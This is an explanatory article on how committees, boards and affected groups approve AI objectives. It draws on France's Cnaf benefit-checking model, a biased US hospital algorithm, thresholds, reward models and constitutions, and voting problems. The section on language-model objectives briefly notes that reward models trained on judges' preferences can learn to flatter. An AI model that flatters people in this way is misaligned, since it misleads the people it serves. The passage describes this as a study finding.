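# How committees, boards and affected groups approve the objectives of AI systems

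## What there is to approve in an AI decision system

Collective approval of AI objectives is the practice of asking a group to accept or refuse the goal that developers give an AI system. The group, or approving body, may be an expert committee, an elected council, a company's board or the people whom the system affects. The objective is the measurable quantity that developers want the system to maximise or minimise, such as clicks on an advertisement or the number of overpaid benefit claims that inspectors find. In *The story of humans versus machines*, a book excerpt on Literary Hub, the economist Maximilian Kasy argues that somebody has to choose the objective and that the choice usually falls to whoever controls the data, computers and expertise.

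In a working system, the choice consists of a series of smaller decisions, many of which look technical. These decisions are unusually easy to see in a French benefits system, because the agency behind it has published the model's code and weights along with the minutes of its ethics committee.

### From purpose to action in a French benefits system

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) heads France's family-benefits system, whose local offices pay 13.8 million households every month. The amounts depend on complicated rules and on what households declare about their income, work and children, and mistakes are common. Since January 2026 the offices have used a new version of a statistical model that ranks households for checking. The model guides fewer than 1% of all checks, since most are automatic comparisons of data, but the previous version accounted for 46% of on-site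 checks by sworn inspectors in 2024.

Cnaf's launch press pack, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), gives the purpose as paying people what the law entitles them to, which includes limiting overpayments and finding money that recipients were owed but did not get.

A model cannot learn to predict "what the law entitles them to", so developers need a target variable, a recorded outcome that stands in for what the model's owners care about. Cnaf's technical description, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026), defines the target as an overpayment of at least €600 in total that lasts at least six months. Of 12,000 randomly sampled files that inspectors had checked, 18% contained such an overpayment. The target excludes underpayments, although they are part of the system's purpose and make up a quarter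 of the money that checks correct.

In June 2025, members of the ethics committee asked why the model ignored underpayments, according to the minutes in Cnaf's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025). The director general pointed to a separate model in preparation, meant to help people claim an in-work benefit. The members raised the question again in October. The answer, according to the minutes of Cnaf's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), was that 90% of underpayments get corrected over time without such a check, against 40% of overpayments. This is a reasonable argument for spending inspectors' time on overpayments, but it is also a judgement about whose losses matter. Someone else could read the same percentages and worry more about a poor household that waits up to two years for its money.

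The next things to approve are the weights, the numbers that set how much each factor counts in a combined score. Cnaf used logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors and converts the sum into a probability. Cnaf publishes each weight as an odds ratio, the number by which a factor multiplies the odds that a household is in the target group. In an invented example, a baseline household has a 10% chance of a long, large overpayment, which is odds of 1 to 9. A second household differs in only two ways. It receives more than €250 a month of *prime d'activité*, a top-up for people on low pay, which multiplies the odds by 2.7, and it has a child who is a student, which multiplies them by 1.5. Its odds are 0.45 to 1, a chance of about 31%. An income of at least twice the minimum wage would halve the odds.

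The computer fits these numbers only after people have decided which factors it may use. Cnaf kept a sensitive factor only if benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments. Gender and home address failed that test. The presence of a child over 19 passed, because several benefits stop at about that age or soon after. Cnaf made an exception for nationality, which it excluded at the start as too sensitive, even though the rules set special conditions for foreigners that can lead to overpayments. It also excluded records of earlier checks and data on how people use their online accounts. This left 17 factors, or 11 for the period since the state began to pre-fill income declarations.

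The target also shapes the weights. Because €600 is a fixed sum, not a share of the benefit, people with larger benefits are more likely to cross it, as the agency acknowledges in its commentary on the weights. Other things equal, the odds of crossing it are 1.9 times as high for households that receive more than €1,400 a month as for those that receive under €200. A percentage target, such as a 10% error, would have produced different weights from the same files. Keeping the €600 figure was also a choice of sorts, because benefits have risen with inflation since 2018 and the same figure now takes in more people.

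A threshold is the score at which a system's output leads to a different action. The French model has no fixed threshold. Inspectors see a list of files in descending order of risk, and how far down they get depends on how many checks the offices carry out. The number of checks also changes the mix of families checked. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025) records an ethics working group's review of the figures for lone-parent families. If the offices check the top 1% of scores, about 138,000 files, lone parents should make up around half of them. At 5%, or 690,000 files, their share should fall to between 40% and 43%. More checks would therefore spread the burden more evenly but place it on many more households. Rotterdam made a similar decision once a year until early 2022. According to the Municipality of Rotterdam's *Reexamining benefit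 recipients*, the city set the number of benefit recipients to call in for an interview and invited those with the highest scores.

The last link is the action taken on the score. In France, a high score makes a check more likely, either on paper or in person, but does not itself cut anyone's benefit. Inspectors can pass over a file for other reasons, such as their planned route for the day. Under the previous model, they left 37% of the files with scores of 0.9 or more unchecked for at least twelve months. A check can still be serious for the person concerned. In Amsterdam, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, a flagged welfare application was not automatically rejected, but investigators could demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home.

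Cnaf argues that the factors serve a legitimate aim and that targeting is necessary when staff are few. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, belongs to a coalition that has challenged the scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The group reports in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that an internal Cnaf study from 2025 recognised discriminatory effects. In *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, called the justification for differences of treatment caused by targeting algorithms approximate. Much of the dispute is about whether the aim justifies the effects, which a more accurate model would not settle.

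### The price of a lower threshold

The choice of a threshold determines how many mistakes of one kind an agency accepts to avoid one mistake of the other kind. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people apply for a benefit and 100 of them are ineligible. The agency can choose between two thresholds on the same risk score.

| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 100 | 300 |
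| Ineligible people caught | 60 | 90 |
| Eligible people wrongly investigated | 40 | 210 |
| Ineligible people missed | 40 | 10 |

Moving to the lower cut-off catches 30 more ineligible people and puts 170 more eligible people through an investigation. If *c* is the value of one catch and *w* is the harm of one wrongful investigation, the lower cut-off is better only if 30*c* is greater than 170*w*, that is, if one catch outweighs the harm of about 5.7 wrongful investigations. Anyone who chooses between the two cut-offs is accepting or rejecting that judgement, even if they have never seen the figure.

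How staff present the options affects how the committee judges them. At the lower cut-off, the agency makes 210 wrongful investigations for 90 catches, or 2.3 per catch. But the higher cut-off would catch 60 of those 90 with far fewer wrongful investigations. The 30 extra catches add an average of 5.7 wrongful investigations each, and a committee that sees only the overall average of 2.3 will think the figure is less than half what it is. More data cannot settle whether 5.7 is too many, because the members must still weigh what an investigation does to an innocent applicant against the money a catch saves.

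### Health spending as a stand-in for health need

A well-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care, such as more nursing attention and easier appointments. The programme was for people with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to measure, but insurers hold complete records of spending, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict each patient's future costs.

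Sicker patients generally cost more, but American health care spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm learned this pattern. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

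The researchers also trained new models on the same records, changing only the target. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs, and about 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The original algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a board that asked only how accurate it was would have found nothing to object to.

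The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers to change the prediction target to one that combined health and cost predictions, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

### How a language model gets its objective

Cost and overpayment can be read from a database, but the quality of a chatbot's answer can't, so developers have to construct a measure of it. They start with preference data, which are records of which of two answers a human or AI judge preferred. They use these to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. Usually, if answer A scores *r*(A) and answer B scores *r*(B), the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts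 the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

The reward model stands in for quality, as spending did for need, and it can go wrong in the same way. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) treats both problems as what statisticians call label bias, in which the recorded labels differ systematically from what people want to predict or reward. For example, judges tend to prefer answers that agree with their own opinions, so a model trained on their judgments can learn to flatter.

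Some developers first write down how a language model should behave in a constitution, which some companies call a model specification. In constitution-based training, an AI judge uses this document to compare or revise answers. A constitution has an advantage over a collection of judgments because people can read and amend it, but even a detailed one leaves open how much each principle counts when two of them conflict.

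A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge scores separately, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty or helps with something harmful. Gaebler and colleagues turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items and used 89 of them in their experiments. An AI judge scored each candidate answer on each item, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores, with weights that could be adjusted. When the researchers raised the weight on fulfilling requests, the models they trained became more helpful and also more harmful. This is the same kind of trade-off as the one between two cut-offs, and a committee could discuss it.

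The starting weights were chosen less deliberately. The researchers fitted them to rankings that AI models made using the constitution as a guide. In each case, the model that made the rankings was the one about to be trained. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not settle which priorities a model should have.

A learned objective of this kind differs from a written formula mainly in legibility, meaning how well a person can tell what the system rewards from what they are shown. The French weights also come from data, but each belongs to a named factor, and the whole list fits on a few pages. The same is broadly true of the formula that ranks candidates for lung transplants in the United States, though it includes fitted survival models. An ordinary reward model's preferences lie in a very large number of parameters that have no separate meaning, so people learn about them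 by testing. A reader can't look up a line for flattery and strike it out. An analyst can also change a formula by editing a weight, whereas changing the priorities of a preference-trained reward model generally means collecting new judgments.

### Who approves, and with what power

Approving bodies differ in what they know and whom they answer to. Expert committees can follow the statistics but are unelected. Councillors answer to voters but often depend on staff to explain the model. A company's board can stop a product, but its first duty is to the company. Some organisers recruit a representative sample of the public, while others go to the affected group, such as patients or benefit recipients, or to associations that speak for them. Cnaf's ethics committee combines several of these groups. When it first met, in March 2025, it had five outside experts, five members from associations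 representing benefit recipients, six from the agency's governing board and five from its staff.

Bodies also differ in which part of the system they review. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes the objective as only one of several decisions a group could make. Others include whether to build the system at all, which data to collect and how to label them. A body that reviews only the finished objective has missed the chance to make those decisions.

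The most important difference between ratification and consultation is power. Ratification is approval by a body whose refusal would stop or change the system, while consultation is input from people who cannot refuse. The two can look alike in a meeting, so telling them apart requires asking what would have happened if the participants had said no. The minutes of the first meeting of Cnaf's ethics committee, *Séance d'installation du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), describe the committee as a forum for dialogue and recommendations with no power of decision. Its work is therefore consultation. It led the agency to add figures on underpayments to its documents, study lone parents more closely and agree on what to monitor after launch, but the target did not change. The only vote recorded in the eight pages of October minutes was on the minutes of the previous meeting.

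In November 2025, two months before the launch, the working group discussed what would change if the target were an overpayment of €1,000 instead of €600. Cnaf replied that nobody could tell without building a whole new model, which would take a disproportionate amount of work, and that earlier descriptive statistics had not pointed to a better figure. A body with a formal veto could have rejected the model at that point, but it could not have compared it with the alternative.

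## Arguments for and against collective approval of objectives

Cnaf's ethics committee could question the €600 target but had no power to change it. Writers who think affected people should have such power give different reasons. Maximilian Kasy points to conflicts of interest, other researchers to the vagueness of words such as "safe", and legal scholars to the duties of public agencies and the sources of political authority. Their arguments support different kinds of approval, some much weaker than a vote.

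### Conflicts of interest

Kasy (2024) argues in *The Political Economy of AI* that the people affected by an AI system should share control of its objective, and of the data and computing power behind it, through public debate and binding collective decisions. Kasy reasons that an AI system maximises a single measurable objective, while people's own objectives often conflict, so almost any system produces winners and losers. Judging the system as a whole therefore requires weighing some people's gains against other people's losses.

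The weighing in the third step has a standard form in welfare economics. If a change to a system alters the welfare of person *i* by d*V*ᵢ, and society gives that person's welfare a weight of ωᵢ, the change in social welfare is

d*F* = Σ ωᵢ · d*V*ᵢ

In the invented example of two cut-offs for investigating benefit applicants, suppose the lower cut-off recovers an extra €60,000 for taxpayers but leads to investigations of 170 more innocent applicants. If each investigation hurts an applicant as much as losing €300 would, the total harm is €51,000. The lower cut-off then produces a net gain of €9,000 if a euro counts equally for everyone, but a net loss of €42,000 if a euro counts twice as much for an applicant as for a taxpayer. Both calculations leave out the 30 people who have to repay the €60,000. Counting their loss at the same rate as the taxpayers' gain would cancel the recovery, so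 the answer also depends on whose losses count. Kasy adds that the calculation can be reversed to find the weights that would justify any policy in force, and that those weights indicate whose interests have power.

The last step, asking the people affected, needs the most support, because a regulator or an elected minister could settle a conflict of interest without consulting them. Kasy gives two reasons for going further. The practical reason is that companies exist to make profits, so their ethical commitments will stay cosmetic, or serve profit, unless outsiders put pressure on them. The other is that self-determination is valuable in itself and should extend to economic life. The practical reason fits a commercial platform better than a public agency such as Cnaf, which has no shareholders. The appeal to self-determination applies to both, but it will persuade only people who already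 want democracy to extend that far.

Kasy (2025), in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, also argues that AI usually becomes controversial because people dispute the objective, not because the system fails to achieve it. The American hospital algorithm only partly fits this claim, because its manufacturer and critics shared an aim, and a better target removed most of the bias without a vote. Collective approval is more useful where people disagree about the aim, as they do over how many innocent people a fraud check should be allowed to disturb.

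Kasy thinks ordinary people can debate the objectives of AI systems because a measurable objective is simple even when the technology is not. This is true of a €600 target but much less true of a reward model, because nobody can tell from its parameters what it rewards.

### Goals that no formula can settle

*Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) starts from an old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough of them does. "Serious overpayment" is vague in the same way. Hardly anyone thinks that €599 is trivial and €600 is serious, but a model needs a cutoff.

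Philosophers disagree about what such vagueness is, and Dobbe and colleagues find three of their views in AI research. The first is that a vague word has a true boundary, but people don't know where it is. Researchers who take this view try to learn human preferences from behaviour, treating the right objective as something to discover. The second is that no single scheme can rank everything people value. Critics who share this view often want to refuse a system outright, as some do with facial recognition. The third is that a word's boundary lies wherever a community agrees to put it. In AI, work on definitions of fairness and on industry standards for measuring bias takes this approach.

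Dobbe and colleagues think that each approach has a shortcoming. Behaviour may be hard to observe, or observing it may require surveillance. Refusal alone does not produce a better design, and developers and users still have to work out how an agreed definition applies to their own case. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal, but they matter to a similar degree. People have to deliberate to choose between such options because more data will not show that one is better.

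This establishes that somebody must make a judgement, which an experienced official could also do. The case for including affected people rests on what they know. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) describes a system that the US Department of Agriculture used to look for food-stamp fraud. In 2002 the department barred several grocers who served East African Muslim communities, because their records showed large purchases minutes apart and many payments in whole dollars. These patterns had innocent explanations. Women shopped in groups of two or three, families without cars bought in bulk, sometimes a whole goat, and people ordered meat by the dollar instead of the pound. Any regular customer could have explained this before the department acted.

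Dobbe and colleagues want designers to treat dissent as information and to keep the option of not building a system if disagreement persists.

Dissent matters most to people who would lose a vote. In the invented benefits example, the lower cut-off sends 210 innocent applicants for investigation, and taxpayers could easily outvote them. Restricting the vote to eligible applicants would not help, because the 690 whom the system leaves alone also outnumber the 210. Ordinary elections can fail minorities in the same way. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, imagines a country in which both main parties support unlawful surveillance of a minority. Its elections could be technically free and still offer that minority no real choice.

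Dobbe and colleagues base their reply on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that dissent makes a majority treat its policy as an experiment it can revise. This gives the minority a hearing but does not protect it. Protection requires rights that no vote can override, or a veto for the people the system harms most, though they can also use a veto to preserve an arrangement that harms others. Majority votes can also produce inconsistent rankings when there are three or more options.

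### Targets and thresholds as policy

American administrative law offers a narrower argument that does not depend on any theory of democracy. When a federal agency makes a substantive decision, it must consider the relevant evidence, give its reasons and leave a record that a court can review. It must usually also publish a proposal and take public comments before it issues a binding rule. These duties mostly do not apply when an agency buys software, because the law treats the purchase as procurement.

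Mulligan and Bamberger argue that this exemption makes no sense for machine learning. A system's designers choose what it predicts and which errors it tolerates. Those choices constrain what staff can do afterwards, and neither the statute nor the science dictates them. They are therefore policy choices, and an agency should make them the way it makes other policy. Courts have reasoned this way about a parole-scoring table, a limit on contaminants in food and a minimum height for fences around dangerous animals. The more exact the number, the harder it is for an agency to claim that it was only interpreting the statute.

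The choice of what a model predicts can become policy without anyone noticing, as with software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. No agency has a record of every crime, so developers predict rearrest instead. Police arrest Black people more often than White people for the same behaviour, and a model trained on arrests reproduces that disparity in its predictions.

Amazon set the default confidence threshold for its face-matching service, Rekognition, at 80%. At that setting, researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrests. Amazon's own guide recommended 99% or more for many police uses. A police force that kept the default had accepted a trade-off between false matches and missed ones, perhaps without discussing it. Agencies often appear to be unaware of such trade-offs.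 Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study that asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about their algorithms. Only one jurisdiction could supply both the algorithm and details of its development.

The legal argument is narrower than Kasy's. It applies only to public agencies, and it supports consultation with a duty to give reasons but not ratification, because a comment period leaves the decision with the agency. Such consultation is more than Cnaf's committee had in some respects, since a court can strike down a decision made without reasons.

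Collective approval also leaves a large role for specialists, though many people would give them the whole job because they think experts judge better. The best reply is to divide the work. A statistician can estimate how many innocent people would be investigated at each cut-off, but can't determine from statistics alone how many of those investigations are justified to catch one more guilty person. Bogiatzis-Gibbons adds that the public need not guide every technical decision, and that a citizens' body can call expert witnesses if it hears competing ones. A team that does all the briefing may in effect make the decision itself, for instance by showing only the average number of wrongful investigations per guilty person caught, rather than the number added by catching one more.

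### Good results without participation

Private developers mostly fall outside administrative law, and the legal scholar Gilad Abiri has tried to extend the idea of public authority to them. His *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) identifies two gaps in the authority of AI systems. People cannot follow the reasoning behind the systems' decisions, and no political community made the rules. A company that publishes a constitution for its model narrows the first gap because anyone can read and criticise the general principles, though these don't explain particular decisions. The second gap remains because the company wrote the document. Abiri proposes that the public help draft a constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would have to use it, or have strong incentives to do so, when training any frontier model within the jurisdiction.

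Abiri calls this proposal a thought experiment and assumes that training on a constitution works as developers say it does. The proposal depends heavily on that assumption. Where principles conflict, the public might have approved the wording while the developer still chose which principles take priority.

The opposite view is that a system earns its authority by working well. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra considers a government in which AI formulates policy and concludes that the lack of participation is not a decisive objection. His defence requires that people keep mechanisms of control and backup, and that they set society's direction and fundamental goals. Even this technocracy therefore leaves the objective to people, though not every affected person would necessarily need a vote on it.

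In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) replies to arguments based on performance by distinguishing alignment from legitimacy. Alignment concerns whether a system pursues good objectives safely. Abiri defines legitimacy as the widespread belief, among people subject to a power, that it is exercised rightfully. Social media companies gave far more people a way to publish, but still faced a public revolt over a few firms setting the rules for speech.

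Because this definition rests on what people believe, the value of participation is an empirical question, and some of the evidence is awkward for Abiri. A study that Abiri cites found that Chinese respondents saw policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate when they had legal form, even without rights guarantees or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. If legal form can make people accept censorship, acceptance cannot be the only reason to let them share in a decision.

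A stronger reply to the technocrat is that someone has to decide what counts as a good result before anyone can say that a system produces it. The lower cut-off performs well if an agency measures only the money it recovers, but it may perform badly if the agency also measures distress among innocent applicants. Good outcomes cannot justify the choice of measure, though they can justify a method for reaching an agreed aim, as they did when the hospital algorithm's maker changed its target.

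Approval can also do harm by making a decision that officials have already taken look legitimate. Abiri calls this "legitimacy-washing" and gives the example of consultations in which participants have no real voice. An applicant who complains about a wrongful investigation might then hear that her own representatives approved the model. Abiri would require credible representation and public records, and would oblige the institution to adopt the participants' proposals or justify departing from them. These conditions make an empty consultation easier to expose, although an institution can still give polished reasons for ignoring the participants.

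### How much power a body has

Two scales help to separate real power from its appearance. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, published the older one in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). It has eight rungs:

- **Non-participation:** manipulation and therapy, in which officials use meetings to win people over or to "cure" them of their complaints.
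- **Tokenism:** informing, consultation and placation, in which people can hear, speak or advise while officials keep the decision.
- **Citizen power:** partnership, delegated power and citizen control, in which citizens negotiate over decisions, hold most of the votes or run the programme themselves.

Cnaf's committee, which gives recipients' associations a seat but can only recommend, would stand on the placation rung.

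The newer scale, which concerns AI directly, comes from *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025). It has six Democracy Levels, modelled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. At each level, an organisation that previously acted alone hands over a further part of the decision. The right-hand column applies the levels to an invented benefits agency.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Setting an overpayment target |
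|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Managers choose the target |
| L1 | Informs the organisation | A panel advises and managers interpret its advice |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it under preset rules | The panel sets €1,000, which managers can overturn on stated grounds |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible | The panel sets €1,000 and managers must use it |
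| L4 | Starts automatically under preset conditions | Every new version of the model triggers a binding panel |
| L5 | Also governs when and how such processes happen | Democratic bodies can change the trigger and the panel's rules |

An organisation can give up different levels of control over different decisions. It might let a panel write the rules for how a model is released and how it should behave, but keep a veto only over the release rules.

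Arnstein's names for the lower rungs of her ladder are criticisms, but Ovadya and colleagues do not treat a higher level as always better. If participants are ill-informed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate, a binding vote commits everyone to a bad decision. They therefore assess the quality of the process, the organisation's ability to bind itself to the result, and public trust separately from the level.

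Neither scale is much use unless the reader knows which question the body may answer. A panel with a binding vote on one finished model would rate L3 on that question, yet it may have less influence over the target than an advisory group that compares five possible targets a year earlier. Companies have a motive to keep the question narrow. Ovadya and colleagues tell them that democratic processes can cost less than forced regulation or a loss of public trust. That is a good reason to hold a vote, but it also encourages companies to put only options they can tolerate on the ballot.

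### Who chooses the voters

Organised groups have more reason to try to capture a body that has more power. A company or campaign group can work for months on an objective that most voters will consider for an afternoon. Kasy suggests choosing members by lot, as courts do with juries, which prevents organised groups from filling the seats with their own people. He also suggests liquid democracy, in which people either vote themselves or pass their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on again. Both methods can still be captured, because people chosen by lot depend on whoever briefs them, and liquid democracy could give a few well-known delegates a great many votes.

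AI systems may also shape the opinions that a vote is supposed to collect, which the Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* treats as a basic obstacle to regulation. If a social network asked its users to approve the objective of their news feed, some would have formed their views on the subject by reading that feed. But when a company sets its own objective, one organised interest already decides, and no rival can outvote it. It is fairer to compare collective approval with that arrangement than with a body that nobody can influence.

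Collective approval faces a bootstrapping problem, because before a body can approve an objective, somebody must decide who belongs to it, what it may decide and how it will count votes. Even choosing members by lot requires someone to draw up a list of names. If these decisions need the approval of the people affected, a second body has to give it, and the same questions arise about that body, so the first decisions have to be made without such approval.

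The choice of who takes part can also determine which objective is approved. Benefit recipients, taxpayers and residents might each choose a different overpayment target. Kasy asks whether the people whose welfare counts should include foreigners, future generations and even animals, but offers no formula for deciding. Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out that it is hard to say exactly whom a system affects and by how much, and that the answer may change quickly.

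One way to stop the regress is to rely on an institution whose authority people already accept. Bogiatzis-Gibbons sees states as the main way to make democratic decisions possible, and Abiri would have legislatures, agencies or other recognised bodies make the rules. This works reasonably well for a national benefits system, but most users of a worldwide chatbot would have no say in the country that writes its rules. Abiri suggests adding local rules to a common set, because different societies rarely recognise a single global settlement.

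Others would accept a flawed process at the start. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes that AI models help produce a global constitution from the views of a vast number of people, and suggests that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to organise it. The article concedes that the participants might be unrepresentative and the document's legitimacy limited, but argues that every constitution people now respect began with exclusions at least as serious. Institutions can gain authority later, but that is less reassuring for people left out at the start, because those whom early democracies excluded often had to fight for generations to get in.

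Approving objectives for a fixed term would shorten the wait to replace bad ones. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a council that would select three AI constitutions and keep them in place for two years. AI laboratories, research organisations and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would check the candidates for missing parts and undue risks. A later council could replace a bad constitution, but it could not correct an unfair choice of council members unless the rules for choosing them also came up for revision.

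## What approving a formula or a reward model commits a body to

A council with fairly chosen members and a binding vote still has to decide what to vote on. It may see a formula, a list of principles or a chatbot's sample answers, and its members may believe that approving one of these settles how the system will behave. Approval often settles less than they believe, even when the formula is only one line long.

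### Weights and importance

In an invented example, a housing service ranks applicants on two scales that both run from 0 to 100:

score = 0.7 × medical need + 0.3 × waiting time

A committee that approves this formula would probably say need counts for more than twice as much as waiting. But suppose only people with serious conditions may apply, so nearly everyone scores between 86 and 94 for need, while scores for waiting cover most of the scale. An applicant with 92 for need and 20 for waiting gets 70.4 points. Another with 88 for need and 60 for waiting gets 79.6 and goes ahead, despite having less need.

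A factor's influence on the ranking depends on its weight multiplied by how much it varies between cases. Variation is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. If need has a weight of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 2 points, and waiting time has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 20, the products are 1.4 and 6. If the two factors are unrelated, the variance of the scores is the sum of the squares of these products, and waiting time accounts for 95% of it. If the service later admitted people with mild conditions, need would vary more and so have more influence on the ranking, even though the formula had not changed.

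In training, too, the influence of each part of a reward depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. In a rubric like the one that Gaebler and colleagues drew from Anthropic's constitution, an item that nearly every answer satisfies hardly affects which answer scores highest, however large its weight. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to train agents by adding a reward for exploring to a reward for doing the task, with weights of λ and 1 − λ. If the exploration reward varies ten times as much between actions as the task reward, it will determine most of what the agent learns, even when λ is 0.5 and the two weights are equal.

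Analysts can rescale the factors so that each varies equally, but they have to do this again whenever the population changes. A body can also approve the effects it wants and have the weights derived from them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for translating between weights and effects. It summarises a system by its "impact", a list with one number for each feature of the outcomes. Each number records how far the system's choices move that feature, on average, compared with choosing at random. To find one person's gain or loss, an analyst multiplies each number by the value that person puts on the feature and adds up the results.

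The calculation also works in reverse. A body could set a limit on the harm to any group, and analysts could then look for the model settings that give the greatest total welfare within that limit. This works only if each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the same features and the analysts know what cases the system will handle, because the same settings have a different impact when the cases change, as in the housing example. A body can also debate outcomes before weights when the formula is simpler, an idea that comes up again in the American vote on lung transplants.

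### Voting on the parts and on the whole

Suppose a three-member committee considers a fraud model's target and its threshold, and each member accepts the system only if both are acceptable.

| | Target | Threshold | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Member 2 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Member 3 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Fails 1–2 |

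A majority accepts each part, but only one of the three members accepts the whole system. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. Each member is consistent, and the chair decides the outcome by choosing whether members vote on the two parts separately or on the whole system. A member's view of one part may also depend on the other. Someone might accept a low threshold if the target covers only large overpayments, but they can't express that condition in a separate vote on the threshold.

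Bachmann and colleagues match many of the decisions in AI development to voting problems that researchers have already studied. Choosing a few performance measures from a long list resembles electing a committee, and some election rules give minorities a fair share of the seats. For choosing a single number, they suggest methods based on the median. If five members propose overpayment targets of €300, €500, €600, €900 and €5,000, the median is €600 and the average is €1,460. The last member could raise the average to €10,460 by asking for €50,000, but the median would stay at €600. Bachmann and colleagues know of no work on choosing measures and thresholds together, which a body approving a whole system has to do.

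Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, if people vote separately on each case the system will face, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, because only the direction of each vote counts. But ignoring strength of feeling can hurt everyone. Suppose three members vote on three rules. Each rule takes 3 points from one member and gives the other two 1 point each, and a different member loses each time. All three rules pass by two votes to one, and every member ends up 1 point worse off than if none had passed. The method is guaranteed to respect unanimous wishes only when all members have the same preferences, so the guarantee does not prevent this outcome.

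A final vote on the whole system would let members avoid both problems. But if they rejected it, the developers would not know what to change, because each part had majority support. A body would therefore do well to debate the parts before voting on the whole.

### Five things to approve in a learned system

A body could give its approval at any of several points in a language model's development.

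| What the body approves | What its members examine | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Written principles | A constitution or model specification | How judges apply principles that conflict |
| Preference data and labelling instructions | Pairs of answers, the judges' choices and their guidance | How training combines the choices and scores new answers |
| Trained reward model | Scores on test answers | Which answers become common when a language model trains on the scores |
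| Behaviour after optimisation | The finished model's answers | Behaviour in new conditions and in later versions |
| Procedure for revision | Rules on who may change what, and when a new vote is due | The content of each later version |

Training data starts to diverge from the approved principles as soon as people begin labelling. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the data the reward model receives. For one of Anthropic's datasets, judges compared some pairs of answers for helpfulness and other pairs for harmlessness. When developers pool the two sets, the reward model learns from the choices without any record of which question the judge was answering. A board that approved the principle "be helpful and harmless" has not decided how many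 comparisons of each kind to include, although this affects which quality takes priority when the two conflict.

### How training settles disagreement

Judges also disagree because they want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when they do, the standard method of training a reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, even if nobody chose that rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen judge prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of random pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so real training matches the rule only approximately.

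The result of a Borda count depends on which alternatives are available. In an invented example, 60% of judges prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 40% prefer B. The developers then add C, a clumsy paraphrase of B. The 60% now rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Adding C changes the Borda winner from A to B.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
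|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Answer A wins until answer C is added. Answer B then gets the highest score, although most judges still prefer A to B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that language models naturally produce many versions of the same answer, so the number of versions in the data can affect the result.

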